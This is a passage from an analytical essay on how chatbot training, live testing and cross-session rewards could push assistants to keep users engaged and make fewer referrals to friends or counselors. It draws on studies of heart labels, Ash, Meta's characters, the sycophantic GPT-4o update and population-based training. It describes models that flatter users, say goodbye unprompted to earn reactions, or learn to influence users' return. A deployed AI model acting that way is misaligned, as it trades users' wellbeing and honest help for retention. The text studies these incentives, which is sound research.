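Training on hearts probably has the opposite effect. Han and colleagues found that users often give hearts to close a conversation on a warm note, and that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. After training, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the model with the smaller weight on hearts and to 2.8% in the model with the larger one. With the larger weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't asked to leave. Both models' replies also contained about half as many follow-up questions as the original model's. Training on a continuation label would have discouraged these behaviors.

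One pair of replies in the paper resembles the breakup example. A user says the day is going badly. The original model offers sympathy and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart also offers to listen, but it ends by introducing a list of resources for immediate support. Han and colleagues attribute its higher score to the resources and the lack of a follow-up question. A kind referral might therefore score well under this label, at least in conversations about feelings. But this is a single pair, chosen to illustrate large score differences, and the higher-scoring reply is also more encouraging in tone. The goodbyes show that a model can get hearts through warmth alone, without referring anyone to a friend or a counselor.

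Two proxies for retention can favor different responses, as an example with invented numbers shows. The referral is rated 0.70 and the question 0.65. If the chance that the user keeps writing is 50% after the referral and 85% after the question, adding a continuation term to the ratings makes the question score higher once the term's weight exceeds one seventh. If the chance of a heart is 0.4% after the referral and 0.1% after the question, adding a heart term favors the referral at any positive weight. Yet continuation and hearts could both be correlated with higher retention across all users.

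A stand-in for retention penalizes a referral that loses a future session only if the referral also lowers the stand-in. An overall correlation with retention doesn't show whether it does, because the correlation averages over jokes, recipes, role-play and all other uses of the chatbot. A company could choose hearts because they predict retention, train on them, and end up with more referrals and fewer return visits from the people referred. It could also train on continuation and discourage referrals that would have brought users back.

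### Training on the return itself

A label that records whether the user returned clearly targets retention, but there is little public evidence that anyone has trained a chatbot's weights on one. An undated blog post by practitioners, *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, describes a design in which a company releases a model, logs conversations, trains reward models on the logs, and uses their scores to update the language model offline before releasing it again. Some of the reward models predict whether the user will return the next day or the next week. The post also suggests learning the weights of the different rewards from historical logs to maximize seven-day retention. The weight w in the formula above would then be learned from data instead of reflecting the developer's judgment about how much retention should count. The post calls retention-based rewards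 experimental and says that live results may not be final, so it is better evidence that practitioners have considered the method than that it works.

The clearest published case of optimizing a chatbot for next-day return changes its instructions instead of its weights. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight cycles of this optimization on Ash, a mental health support chatbot from Slingshot AI. In each cycle, a group of AI agents analyzed recent conversations and proposed new versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions Ash receives before every conversation. Clinical experts reviewed the proposals. The company then tested one to three of them on live users for about 48 hours and kept the version with the largest gain in next-day return, provided it passed checks for safety and flattery.

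Seven of the eight cycles produced a new winner. Multiplying the measured gains gives a 29.4% rise in next-day return, but that overstates the effect, because the version that wins a noisy test has usually been lucky. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues estimate a gain of 13.2% (95% interval 4.4% to 22.7%). Only two of the winning versions were clearly better than their predecessors on their own. The typical error in measuring one version was about 3%, larger than the estimated spread of 1.9% in the versions' true effects. Next-day return is thus a usable target for changes that affect thousands of conversations, even if the result of any one test is uncertain.

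The next-day measure is also a defensible target, up to a point. Zhu and colleagues chose it because the servers log it automatically, while symptom questionnaires burden users and many people don't complete them. They also cite a study of Ash in which heavier use was associated with greater improvement in depression scores. That association doesn't show what happens to someone who follows a suggestion to see a counselor, gets better and stops using Ash, and the next-day measure would record this person as a loss.

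The published excerpts of the resulting instructions tell Ash to let the user decide how deep a conversation goes, to give practical advice when the user wants it, and to stop asking about a subject when the user sets a boundary. These rules don't read like an attempt to keep people talking no matter what. The excerpts contain no instruction for or against referring people elsewhere, though some of the rules could make Ash more likely to suggest calling a friend.

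The checks for safety and flattery overrode retention at least once. In the fourth cycle, the company rejected a version that made Ash's replies briefer, despite an acceptable result on next-day return, because about 14% of its messages were flattering, compared with under 3% for the existing version. The safety check covers failures such as unsafe planning with suicidal users, and the company also monitors whether Ash follows its crisis protocol. Zhu and colleagues report no measure of ordinary referrals to friends, relatives or counselors, so a version of the prompt that made those referrals rarer could have passed every check they describe.

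## The case that repeated release and retraining reward retention

A company can choose between whole models the way Slingshot AI chose between instructions for Ash, by comparing them on live users and releasing the one that brings people back. This version selection lets later use affect the product without changing any reward. If five candidates happen to differ in how often they suggest a counselor, and the ones that do so less often keep more users, the company is more likely to release one of those.

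Retraining can also reward retention, because live users supply the prompts for the next model and sometimes the ratings. People who leave stop supplying both, so the next model learns from those who stayed.

### Meta's seven-day tests

Meta's work on its AI characters is the best-documented case of version selection. For each new version or promising change to the training recipe, Nie and colleagues randomly assigned users to the new model or the current one, usually with 10% of traffic each, and compared the two groups over a week on two measures:

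breadth = average over all users of (periods with engagement / periods in the week)

depth = total engagement / number of users with any engagement

Breadth is close to short-term retention. If the periods are days, a user who opens the app on six days after the open-ended question contributes 6/7, and one who opens it on two days after the referral contributes 2/7. Depth is less predictable because anyone who stays away all week drops out of the average. Suppose three users send 2, 10 and 12 messages. Depth rises from 8 to 11 if a referral keeps the lightest user away all week, but falls to 5 if it instead cuts the heaviest user's messages from 12 to 3. The one-week limit also leaves out much of the usage lost after a referral, since a month's absence counts for seven days at most.

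Meta deployed eight versions after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of them improved both breadth and depth. The fourteenth version had the largest gain in breadth, 8.8%, and raised depth by 11.2%. Another version had the largest gain in depth, 19.4%. The exception was the twelfth version, which left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and lowered depth by 2.9%.

These results show that a company can raise engagement over several releases while its reinforcement learning scores only single replies. They don't show that fewer referrals contributed to the increase, because Nie and colleagues report no measure of referrals. Some of the gains also have other explanations. Letting users ask for images raised breadth by 1.7% in one release, and letting the characters offer images unprompted contributed to a further 2.1% gain in the next.

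The twelfth version was one of the eight that Meta deployed, despite its poor result, so Meta was not simply picking the best of many finalists. Much of the live tests' influence came through the engineers, who looked for the reasons behind each result and changed the process. After the twelfth version, they began to treat a new model as suspect if the reward model scored its replies higher than the old model's more than 65% of the time. They also changed the annotation guidelines to reduce emojis, and switched to a form of GRPO after a live test showed 1.52% more breadth than with their previous algorithm. User engagement thus affected how Meta trained later versions, as well as which version users got.

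### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 is a clearer example of choosing among finalists. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose it. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, which OpenAI then tested on some of its users. The standout was a version known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

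Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users too much. OpenAI released HH anyway, on April 25. Users complained immediately, and by that Sunday the company had decided to return to GG, the version from late March.

OpenAI's account matches most of this but doesn't mention daily return. OpenAI says that its live tests compare measures including thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", which could well cover return visits. It says it launched the update because of positive signals from the users who tried it. The accounts differ more on the warnings. OpenAI says that its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users, although some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries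 report, citing three employees, that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The episode is good evidence that a company with a short training horizon can still weigh return visits when it chooses a model. It is weaker evidence that return visits decided the outcome, because HH also won on users' preferences and might have won on those alone. Separating the two would require a case where the company had to choose between a version that people liked more and one that they returned to more. A model that made more good referrals could force that choice, but neither account describes such a case. The live test didn't screen out HH's flattery, but selection didn't create it either. OpenAI attributes the flattery to changes in training, including a new reward for thumbs-up clicks.

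Afterward, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when live tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. The effect on referrals depends on how the company measures satisfaction. A survey a month later could credit the suggestion to see a counselor, while counting visits over that month would penalize the suggestion more than a one-week test does.

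Companies sometimes release a model that users find less appealing. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

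### Selection among short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues studied a more extreme kind of selection in small simulations. They started from the cooperation test described earlier, which is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

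Always cooperating earns more in the long run (0 per step) than always defecting (−0.5 per step). Agents trained with REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient method, still learned to defect, which counts as passing the test.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20%, including their weights, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The individual learners still used REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0. They often learned to cooperate when populations were large and intervals were short.

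A longer horizon is only part of the reason, because the agents cooperated even when selection came after every step and used only that step's reward. An agent that has been defecting for some time earns −0.5, and one that has been cooperating earns 0, so selection copies the cooperator. An agent that has just switched to defecting earns +0.5, and selection may copy it, but its reward drops to −0.5 at the next step. Selection compares agents whose rewards already reflect their own past actions, whereas REINFORCE compares actions, and defecting is always the better action.

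Two control experiments separated these mechanisms. In one, a second policy gradient replaced population-based training and maximized the sum of rewards over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only with intervals longer than one step, so a longer horizon can be enough to produce it. In the other, the Q-learning experiment, correlation alone produced cooperation.

The Q-learning result is more fragile than three failures in five runs suggests. In the full set of 30 runs, 10 failed. All 10 started as if the agent had just cooperated, and with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without these starting conditions, the agent always learned to defect. When the agent did learn to cooperate, however, the cooperation persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps.

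A second test used prediction instead of rewards. The learner had to predict two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict in the next round. Learners did not exploit this effect under ordinary training, but often did under population-based training with many learners.

A live test of chatbots is more like the step-by-step selection than like REINFORCE. By the sixth day, each version is talking with the users its own replies kept. A version that asks open-ended questions has more of its users left, just as the cooperating agent starts from a better position. In the live test, the company also counts return visits directly.

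Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call context swapping. The learners rotate through copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to the next learner to arrive there. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with 10 learners and selection at every step. A chatbot company could do the equivalent by assigning each session, instead of each user, to a random version. If a referral then kept a user away, all the versions would lose sessions equally. But the company could no longer measure which version retains users, and that measurement may be the reason it ran the test.

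Later discussion has applied these results to language models but has not tested them on such models. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post about AI systems that never give up reward now for reward later, similarly argues that policy gradients should teach agents to defect, while selection among whole policies could favor cooperation. In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, one of the original researchers proposes training a language model with short-horizon reinforcement learning in the prisoner's dilemma environment. The post gives no results and says the test evaluates learning algorithms, not finished models. A chatbot's answers to a prisoner's dilemma puzzle would therefore be weak evidence of whether its training rewards retention.

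### A simulated user base

The same paper includes a simulated news recommender, which comes closer to a chatbot company because users can become more or less loyal. The simulation has ten types of users and ten types of articles. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender picks an article, and the user clicks on something. Users who are interested in the articles at the top become more likely to visit again, and seeing a type of article increases their interest in it. The recommender learns only to predict the next click.

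In 20 trials, Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without population-based training. Population-based training, which selected recommenders every ten steps based only on accuracy, made them accurate sooner. It also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and it increased the total change in interests. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

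The simulation has such shifts built in, so it tests whether selection increases them. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, selection increased the shifts only if they were right more than 60% of the time. Below that, recommenders under selection caused less change than those not under selection. The results also held only if the user types started out about equally common and the user base changed faster than people's interests did.

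*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reports a rerun of the simulation with 100 random starts and explains why context swapping failed. Swapping slowed learning at first, so users' interests drifted less. But training in varied environments also made the recommenders more accurate, and interests eventually drifted more than without swapping. Because each recommender returned to the same environments after a full rotation, swapping weakened its incentive to change them but didn't remove it. Some drift occurred even when recommendations were random, so drift alone doesn't prove that a system has learned to cause it.

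The paper proposes selecting recommenders by how well each would have done if it had not influenced users' interests, calculated, for example, by holding those interests at their starting values. This reduced the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy. It did not noticeably change the drift in loyalty, and the researchers did not want it to, because they considered it acceptable to build loyalty by serving people well.

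The relevant effect of a referral is on whether the user returns. A company could in principle compare chatbots as if they all had the same return rate, which would remove the advantage of keeping users who no longer need the chatbot. This is easier in a simulation than with real users. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* points out that experiments alone cannot identify the required effects beyond a single step, so a company would also need assumptions about how its users would otherwise have behaved.

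### How much one release can change

Choosing a chatbot to release is much weaker selection than population-based training:

| | Recommender simulation | Meta's characters |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 20 | The new version and the current one |
| Frequency | Every 10 steps | Eight versions in about nine months |
| Basis for comparison | Accuracy | A week of engagement, plus safety and quality checks |
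| What later models inherit | The winners' weights | User conversations, labels and the training recipe |

The largest difference between the simulation and company practice may be how habits are inherited. In the simulation, the winning model is copied, so any habit stored in its weights survives. Meta started each version from Llama 3.1, so a habit of avoiding referrals could carry over only through the training data or the training recipe. OpenAI likewise describes its updates as new rounds of training on a pre-trained base model.

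The number of options also limits how much selection can contribute. A choice among k candidates can carry at most log₂ k bits of information about users into the next model. Choosing among five finalists carries at most 2.3 bits, and eight decisions to accept or reject a version carry at most 8 in total. By comparison, picking which 4 of 20 learners to copy and which 4 to replace can carry about 23 bits. A run of 2,000 steps with selection every ten steps makes 200 such choices.

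Suppose a chatbot either refers the user or doesn't in each of twenty rare situations. Setting these behaviors separately takes 20 bits of information, far more than one choice among five finalists provides. But choosing the warmer of two models takes only one bit, because training has already supplied the details of what the warmer model writes, and that choice can change millions of conversations.

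Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, turn this kind of limit into a bound on the size of the gain. They study analysts who calculate many results and report the most striking one. If each result varies around its true value with a spread of at most σ, and I is the information that the choice carries about that variation, the average exaggeration is at most σ√(2I). For the best of k results, this gives

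average exaggeration ≤ σ√(2 ln k)

With five equally good chatbots, luck would therefore make the winner of a noisy live test look better than it is by at most 1.8σ on average. Likewise, if the candidates' true effects on retention have a standard deviation of σ, choosing the best of five improves retention by at most 1.8σ over an average candidate. If those effects follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is about 1.16σ, even with perfect measurement.

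How much of this affects referrals depends on how much they contribute to the differences in retention. With i as the winner's expected lead in standard deviations, here 1.16, and bell curves throughout, a trait shifts on average by

shift in trait = i × Cov(trait, test score) / SD(test score)

In an invented example, five candidates differ in warmth and in how often they refer people. Differences in warmth make overall return rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and measurement error adds another 0.5 points. One user in twenty has a problem for which a referral is an option. The rate at which candidates refer these users has a standard deviation of 10 points, and a referral lowers a user's chance of returning by 15 points. Differences in referral rates therefore make overall return rates vary with a standard deviation of only 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.15, or 0.075 percentage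 points.

If warmth and referrals are unrelated, the winning version is warmer than average by about one standard deviation, but its referral rate is only 0.8 points lower. If one user in a thousand has such a problem, as might be true of an acute crisis, the referral rate falls by less than 0.02 points. Direct selection against rare referrals is therefore negligible in a single release. Ten releases could lower the rate of more common referrals by about 8 points, but only if each new model fully inherited the change and nothing counteracted it.

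A correlation between warmth and referral matters much more. If it is −0.5, meaning warmer candidates tend to keep people talking instead of referring them, the winner's referral rate is about 6 points lower after one release, mostly as a side effect of selecting for warmth. If it is +0.5, the rate is about 4.5 points higher. Model Behavior criticizes HH as too eager to keep conversations going, a broad trait that could lower referrals. But the goodbyes and offers of resources that Han and colleagues saw with heart reactions suggest the opposite effect, so the direction is hard to predict without measuring referrals directly.

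OpenAI also often tests many small adjustments to training separately before combining them. Thirty such decisions could supply up to 30 bits, although the company doesn't say how many involve live users. The limit on bits applies only to the choice between versions, and engineers who read conversations to find out why a version lost users learn far more than that. If they concluded that the model sent people away too often, they could deliberately change just that behavior.

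### When satisfied users stop rating

The second path needs no live test and no one who wants retention. Suppose 100 users rate replies about breakups. Half rate a referral 0.9 and half rate it 0.5, for an average of 0.70. Everyone rates the open-ended question 0.65, so training favors the referral. The referral then helps many of the people who liked it, and 60% of that group no longer need the chatbot. Twenty of them are left, along with all fifty who disliked the referral:

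(20 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.5) / 70 = 0.614

The referral now scores below the question. With the same penalty for drifting as before (β = 0.05) and even starting odds, the model refers 73% of the time after the first round of training and 33% after the second. The rate falls even though no one changed their mind about referrals and no reward includes return visits.

The average rating of referrals can fall even if no one stops using the chatbot. If the users who liked the referral go from ten sessions a month to four, and everyone rates replies at the same rate per session, the average is the same as if 60% of those users had left, because lighter users contribute fewer ratings.

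In this example, the ranking reverses once more than 40% of the satisfied group has left. Adding more than 50 newcomers with the same even split of opinions would restore the referral's lead, so the effect should be weaker in a fast-growing product. Dissatisfied users may also leave. If 60% of the people who disliked the referral left instead, its average would rise to 0.79. So the loop penalizes referrals only if the people who value them leave faster than the people who don't.

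The ranking also reverses only if the reward model can't distinguish the two groups. If people who would welcome a referral write differently, for example by mentioning a close friend, the reward model can learn a score of 0.9 for their conversations and 0.5 for the others. Losing some of the first group then leaves fewer examples, but those that remain still support a score of 0.9. If both groups send much the same messages, the score for a given message depends on who is left to rate the replies.

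This differs from the incentive that selection revealed in the prisoner's dilemma. The departures don't increase the first model's reward, and its training doesn't favor replies that would change who rates the next model. The second model makes fewer referrals because it learned from a different group of people. A company could see referrals fall this way without having given any model an incentive to retain users.

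Whether the loop operates depends mostly on who supplies the ratings. Meta's main reward comes from paid annotators, who don't stop work because a referral helped a user. OpenAI's April 2025 update rewarded clicks from ChatGPT users, who can leave after a referral helps them. Anyone training on such clicks could check for the effect by weighting departed users' earlier ratings as if those users had stayed.

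Using paid annotators doesn't keep the labels constant either. One of Meta's reward models agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the comparisons in the newest batch it had trained on, but on only 56 to 58% in the next three batches, even though the guidelines had barely changed. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. This shows that retraining on fresh data can change a reward model considerably. It isn't evidence that satisfied users had left, because many things could cause the drop, including new model behavior and new kinds of conversations.

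Old models can also influence new ones through the conversations used as prompts. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated the style of earlier turns in the conversation. A version that rarely refers people could pass on that habit by filling the next round's prompts with conversations in which the chatbot never suggests anyone else. The effect would probably be weaker than for emojis, because emojis can appear in every message, while a referral may come up once in a conversation or not at all.

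## The case that assistants trained across sessions will learn to avoid referrals

Live tests and retraining let later use influence a chatbot between training runs. A developer could also count later use within a run by combining rewards from many sessions with the same user. Losing sessions to a referral would then directly lower the reward, and training could teach the model to avoid losing them. Developers decide separately whether an assistant remembers its users and whether its rewards are combined across sessions, so an assistant with memory may not be trained this way.

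### Memory and reward

Memory is what the model can read about earlier sessions when it writes a reply, such as a file of notes on the user. The reward is what adjusts the weights. A developer can extend either one across sessions without extending the other:

| | Reward from one session | Reward from several sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Lost sessions don't count, and every user looks new | Lost sessions can count, so the model can learn to refer less in general |
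| Memory | The model can use a person's history, but lost sessions don't count | The model can learn to refer less to the particular users it would lose |

Memory alone adds information to the prompt x but doesn't change the reward R. Notes from earlier sessions might show that the user felt better after calling a friend about their last breakup, and the model could suggest calling again. Or the notes might show that the user dislikes advice to find a counselor, and the model could stop giving it. Either way, training scores the reply on the conversation, so the user's absence next month doesn't affect the weights.

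A reward that spans sessions works even if the model has no memory between them, because the comparison happens during training. The model receives only the user's current message about a breakup. But if asking questions leads to more later reward than giving referrals across thousands of such users, the training update makes the model more likely to ask questions with all of them.

A model that is trained across sessions and keeps notes on users can treat them differently. Suppose every user comes back for ten later sessions after the open-ended question. After a referral, half still come back ten times because their friends are busy, and half come back only twice because their friends help. If each later session adds 0.65 to the score, the referral loses nothing from later sessions in the first group and 5.2 in the second. A model that can't tell the groups apart learns to ask everyone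 the question. A model whose notes distinguish them can keep referring the first group, where the referral scores slightly higher, and stop referring the people whose friends would have helped.

### Adding, averaging and discounting

In the running example, the referral earns 0.70 now and leads to six later sessions, and the question earns 0.65 and leads to ten. Suppose each later session also earns 0.65. The result depends on how the developer combines these numbers. The last column again assumes even starting odds and a drift penalty of β = 0.05.

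| How rewards combine | Referral | Question | Share of referrals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| This reply only | 0.70 | 0.65 | 73% |
| Sum over sessions | 4.60 | 7.15 | Almost 0% |
| Average per session | 0.657 | 0.650 | 54% |
| Sum, discount of 0.95 per session | 3.97 | 5.61 | Almost 0% |
| Sum, discount of 0.5 per session | 1.34 | 1.30 | 69% |

The plain sum of session scores turns a slight preference for the referral into a large preference for the question. It is equivalent to setting w, the earlier weight on later sessions, to 0.65, which is 52 times the level at which the preference flipped. A developer who uses this sum could give later sessions that much weight without deciding what a visit is worth. Even with a drift penalty 20 times as strong, the share of referrals would fall to 7%.

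Better ratings for referrals could not close the gap of 2.55. If replies score between 0 and 1, a perfect score would add only 0.30 to the referral. In the earlier crisis example, the crisis line scored 0.70 higher than the question, but losing two later sessions would lower the total by 1.30. Training on that total could therefore penalize even emergency referrals that raters regard as essential, unless the developer protects them with a separate rule.

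Averaging favors the referral because missing sessions don't lower an average. The referral's lead shrinks from 0.05 to 0.007, though, since one reply's score now counts for only a seventh of the average. But averaging can also reward a model for keeping a user away on their worst nights, if sessions on those nights score low.

With a discount of γ per session, a user who returns six times instead of ten removes the last four terms from the sum, so the referral wins only if

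0.65 (γ⁷ + γ⁸ + γ⁹ + γ¹⁰) < 0.05

This holds when γ is below about 0.62. At that level, the fifth later session counts for 9% of its reward. If the discount applies per day, delays between sessions matter as well as missing sessions. If a user comes back every three days after the question and every five days after the referral, the referral earns more total discounted reward only when the daily discount factor is below about 0.44.

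A longer horizon penalizes referrals only if extra sessions themselves add reward, so all of these results depend on how much each one adds. If each later session added 0.01 instead of 0.65, losing four would lower the total by 0.04, and the plain sum would still favor the referral.

That amount can be arbitrary, because the reward model learns the differences between scores but not their zero point. The baseline cancels the zero point when each episode is one reply, but not when the number of sessions varies. Subtracting 0.65 from every score would make each later session add nothing to the total, and the referral would come out ahead by 0.05. Adding 10 instead would make each lost session lower the total by 10.65. A developer who sums such scores therefore has to decide how a session compares with no session, which the raters never judged.

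Training can also penalize extra interaction. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) train small models to play Twenty Questions, where the "long horizon" is a single game of up to 20 turns. The reward includes a penalty for extra turns, and the models learn to find the answer with fewer questions. A chatbot developer could likewise reward only solving the problem and subtract a small penalty for each session, so a referral that solved it sooner would receive a higher reward.

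### Recommenders trained on return visits

Recommender systems offer the clearest precedent for a reward that counts later sessions. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe one at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. A session starts when the user opens the app and ends when the user leaves. The system tries to minimize

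T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time between the end of the first session and the start of the second, T₂ is the next gap, and so on. The discount is 0.95 from one session to the next and 1 within a session, so a long session doesn't make the following gap count for less. If a user returned every three days indefinitely, the sum would be 60 days. With a return every five days it would be 100. These are roughly the gaps after the question and the referral in the running example, so this reward would favor the question regardless of how good either reply was.

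A second network, called a critic, estimates the whole sum from the user's situation and the action taken, so the system doesn't have to wait for it. When the user returns, the critic corrects its estimate using the gap that just ended plus its discounted estimate for the sessions still to come. The recommender learns from the critic, so consequences that take a month to unfold can affect the weights gradually, as each gap ends.

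Return times are noisy and depend on a person's habits, so Cai and colleagues divide each return time by its predicted value and cap the result at 3. They train separate policies for more and less active users, and give less weight to examples that no longer match the current policy's behavior. They also reward watch time and interactions such as likes, because policies learn slowly from a signal that comes only at the end of a session. The cap would reduce the penalty for some referrals. A user who was predicted to return in one day but stayed away for a month would add 3 to the penalty instead of 30.

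Cai and colleagues first tested the method in a simulator built from the app's usage data, with these results:

| Method | Next-day retention in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Standard search for good ranking settings | 58.7% |
| Learning from the next gap only (γ = 0) | 59.6% |
| Learning from later gaps too (γ = 0.9) | 60.1% |
| Full method | 61.8% |

Extending the horizon to count later gaps added half a percentage point, less than the 1.7 points added by the techniques for handling noise, delay and sparse rewards. A label for only the next return provided some of the benefit.

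In a live test, Kuaishou randomly divided users between the new method and the standard search. After about 100 days, the new method had raised app openings by 0.45%, daily users by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. These effects are small, but Cai and colleagues consider even a 0.01% change in retention statistically significant on such platforms. The company put the method into full use.

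Pinterest chose signals that arrive sooner. Its researchers, Wang and colleagues, turned the behavior that predicted later visits into three kinds of reward:

- a discounted sum of actions such as saves and downloads later in the same session
- a penalty when the user opens an image and closes it almost immediately
- a bonus when the user engages with an image unlike any of their established interests

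They added these rewards to existing ranking models, either by adding extra predictions or by giving some training examples more weight. They avoided policy gradients because those are hard to train and deploy. In live tests on Pinterest's home page, the first reward increased sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by 0.1%. Adding rewards for deeper sessions to the model that ranks notifications increased weekly users by about 0.11%.

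At first, the penalty used a one-second cutoff for everyone. Overall results on the home page improved, but engagement and retention trended downward among less active users. A half-second cutoff for that group fixed the problem. A reward meant to bring people back can therefore drive some of them away even when overall results improve.

Kuaishou's reward spans sessions, while the Pinterest rewards that Wang and colleagues tested cover only one session and serve as a proxy for what happens afterward. Another Pinterest project, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), targets users' later visits to images they have saved. These visits may come weeks afterward and have many causes besides the original recommendation.

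### What carries over to chatbots

The critic also works well here. A developer could train a network to read a conversation and estimate the discounted sum of the user's later session rewards, then add the estimate to the score of the last reply. With the discount of 0.95, a correct estimate would be 3.27 after the referral and 4.96 after the question, which gives the totals of 3.97 and 5.61 in the table above. The model would still write only one reply per episode. Training on single conversations can thus include a reward that spans sessions, much as it can include a predicted return, although the critic estimates a whole series of sessions instead of one event.

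Kuaishou's ranking decisions are a poor model for a chatbot's replies. Its policy sets eight numbers that control how much predicted watch time, likes, comments and similar behavior count when the app ranks videos. It does this for every batch of six videos, so each user supplies many examples of much the same decision. A chatbot chooses among countless possible replies, and an occasion to suggest a counselor may arise only once in months. No setting of the eight numbers can make the app suggest that the user close it and call a friend. The live test shows that this kind of training can increase visits, but it doesn't show that a system able to refer people elsewhere would learn to avoid doing so.

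The effects of a referral may also build up over several sessions, unlike those of a dull batch of videos. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) draws on recent studies to argue that people often receive emotional support from a general assistant by accident, while using it for something else, and that a good experience makes them more likely to choose AI over other people the next time. If so, the open-ended question could bring in more sessions with each month, and a referral that strengthens a friendship could gradually reduce them. A label for the next return would miss most of this, but a reward that spans sessions could include it.

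To train on such effects without experimenting on real people, a developer would need simulated users who can leave. Kuaishou's simulator predicts whether a user returns on each of the next ten days. Most published simulators for chatbots don't predict whether users return.

### How far assistants have come

Researchers can now simulate chatbot users over many sessions, but these users always come back. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user 20 problems, one per session, and three preferences about how the assistant should help. After each session, the assistant writes notes for the next one. The training reward depends on whether the notes cover the preferences the user voiced in that session, not on how later sessions go, although better notes do help in later sessions. Before this training, one small model solved 1.03% fewer tasks with memory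 than without it. Afterward, it solved 3.43% more with memory. The benchmark also counts shorter conversations as better, the opposite of what a retention reward would do.

*Momento* (2026) tests assistants' memory with more changeable users, whose goals and preferences shift between sessions and who return to unfinished tasks. It does not use these users to train assistants.

Language models have been trained with rewards that span sessions, but those rewards teach the models what to remember. In *Memory-R2*, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) train a model to extract facts from a series of conversations and to add, update or delete entries in a memory store. The series grows from 8 to 16 to 32 sessions during training. A separate model then answers questions from the store, and the reward is the accuracy of its answers, minus a penalty if the store grows too large. The conversations are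 fixed transcripts, so nothing the model does can end them early.

Yan and colleagues also faced a form of the credit assignment problem that would arise with a chatbot. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but if attempts store different facts in the first session, their tasks differ in the second. The researchers therefore save the memory as it stood before a session and run several attempts from that point. A developer could do this with a simulated user who has just been through a breakup, trying the referral in one run and the question in another, but couldn't repeat the same evening with a real user.

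*Learning to Remember* (2026) describes a similar system, in which the reward for each memory-writing session is the average result of the later sessions where the model answers questions. Because the reward is an average, extra sessions would not raise it by themselves, as in the averaged version of the breakup example.

The published reward that comes closest to depending on a user's return is probably the one that Ke, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations*, call a "cross-session truth reward". One agent decides whether to save what the user has just said, and another decides when to retrieve it. If a saved memory contributes to a later reply, the quality score of that reply goes back to the decision to save it:

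reward for saving = immediate estimate of usefulness + λ × quality of the later reply

The second term is zero if nobody ever uses the memory, which would happen if the user never came back. But these agents only save and retrieve memories, while a separate language model writes the replies, and the experiments use existing datasets of conversations. A reward like this could penalize a referral after which the user stayed away if it were used to train the model that talks to the user.

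Other memory training has no such link. In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe their goal as the long-term usefulness of memory and write it as a discounted sum over turns. But they reward each turn for correct formatting, the right choice of action, accurate content and brevity, so the sum leaves out what happens to the user.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, use a person's history to compute the reward. They summarize each user's past conversations in a short description, generate 64 replies to a new message, and score the replies with a reward model that also receives the description. They then train on the pair of highest- and lowest-scoring replies. The history may span months, but each score applies to one reply. Such training could make referrals rarer for a user described as loving long talks, even though the reward does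 not count visits.

Some training gives the model neither memory across conversations nor a reward that extends beyond one. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) reward a model for improving its guess about what kind of person it is talking to, such as a student who learns best through stories. An open-ended question may earn more of this reward than an early referral because it reveals more about the person, but the guess and the reward both end with the conversation.

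| System | Does the reward cross sessions? | Could a lost session lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Yes, through time until return | Yes |
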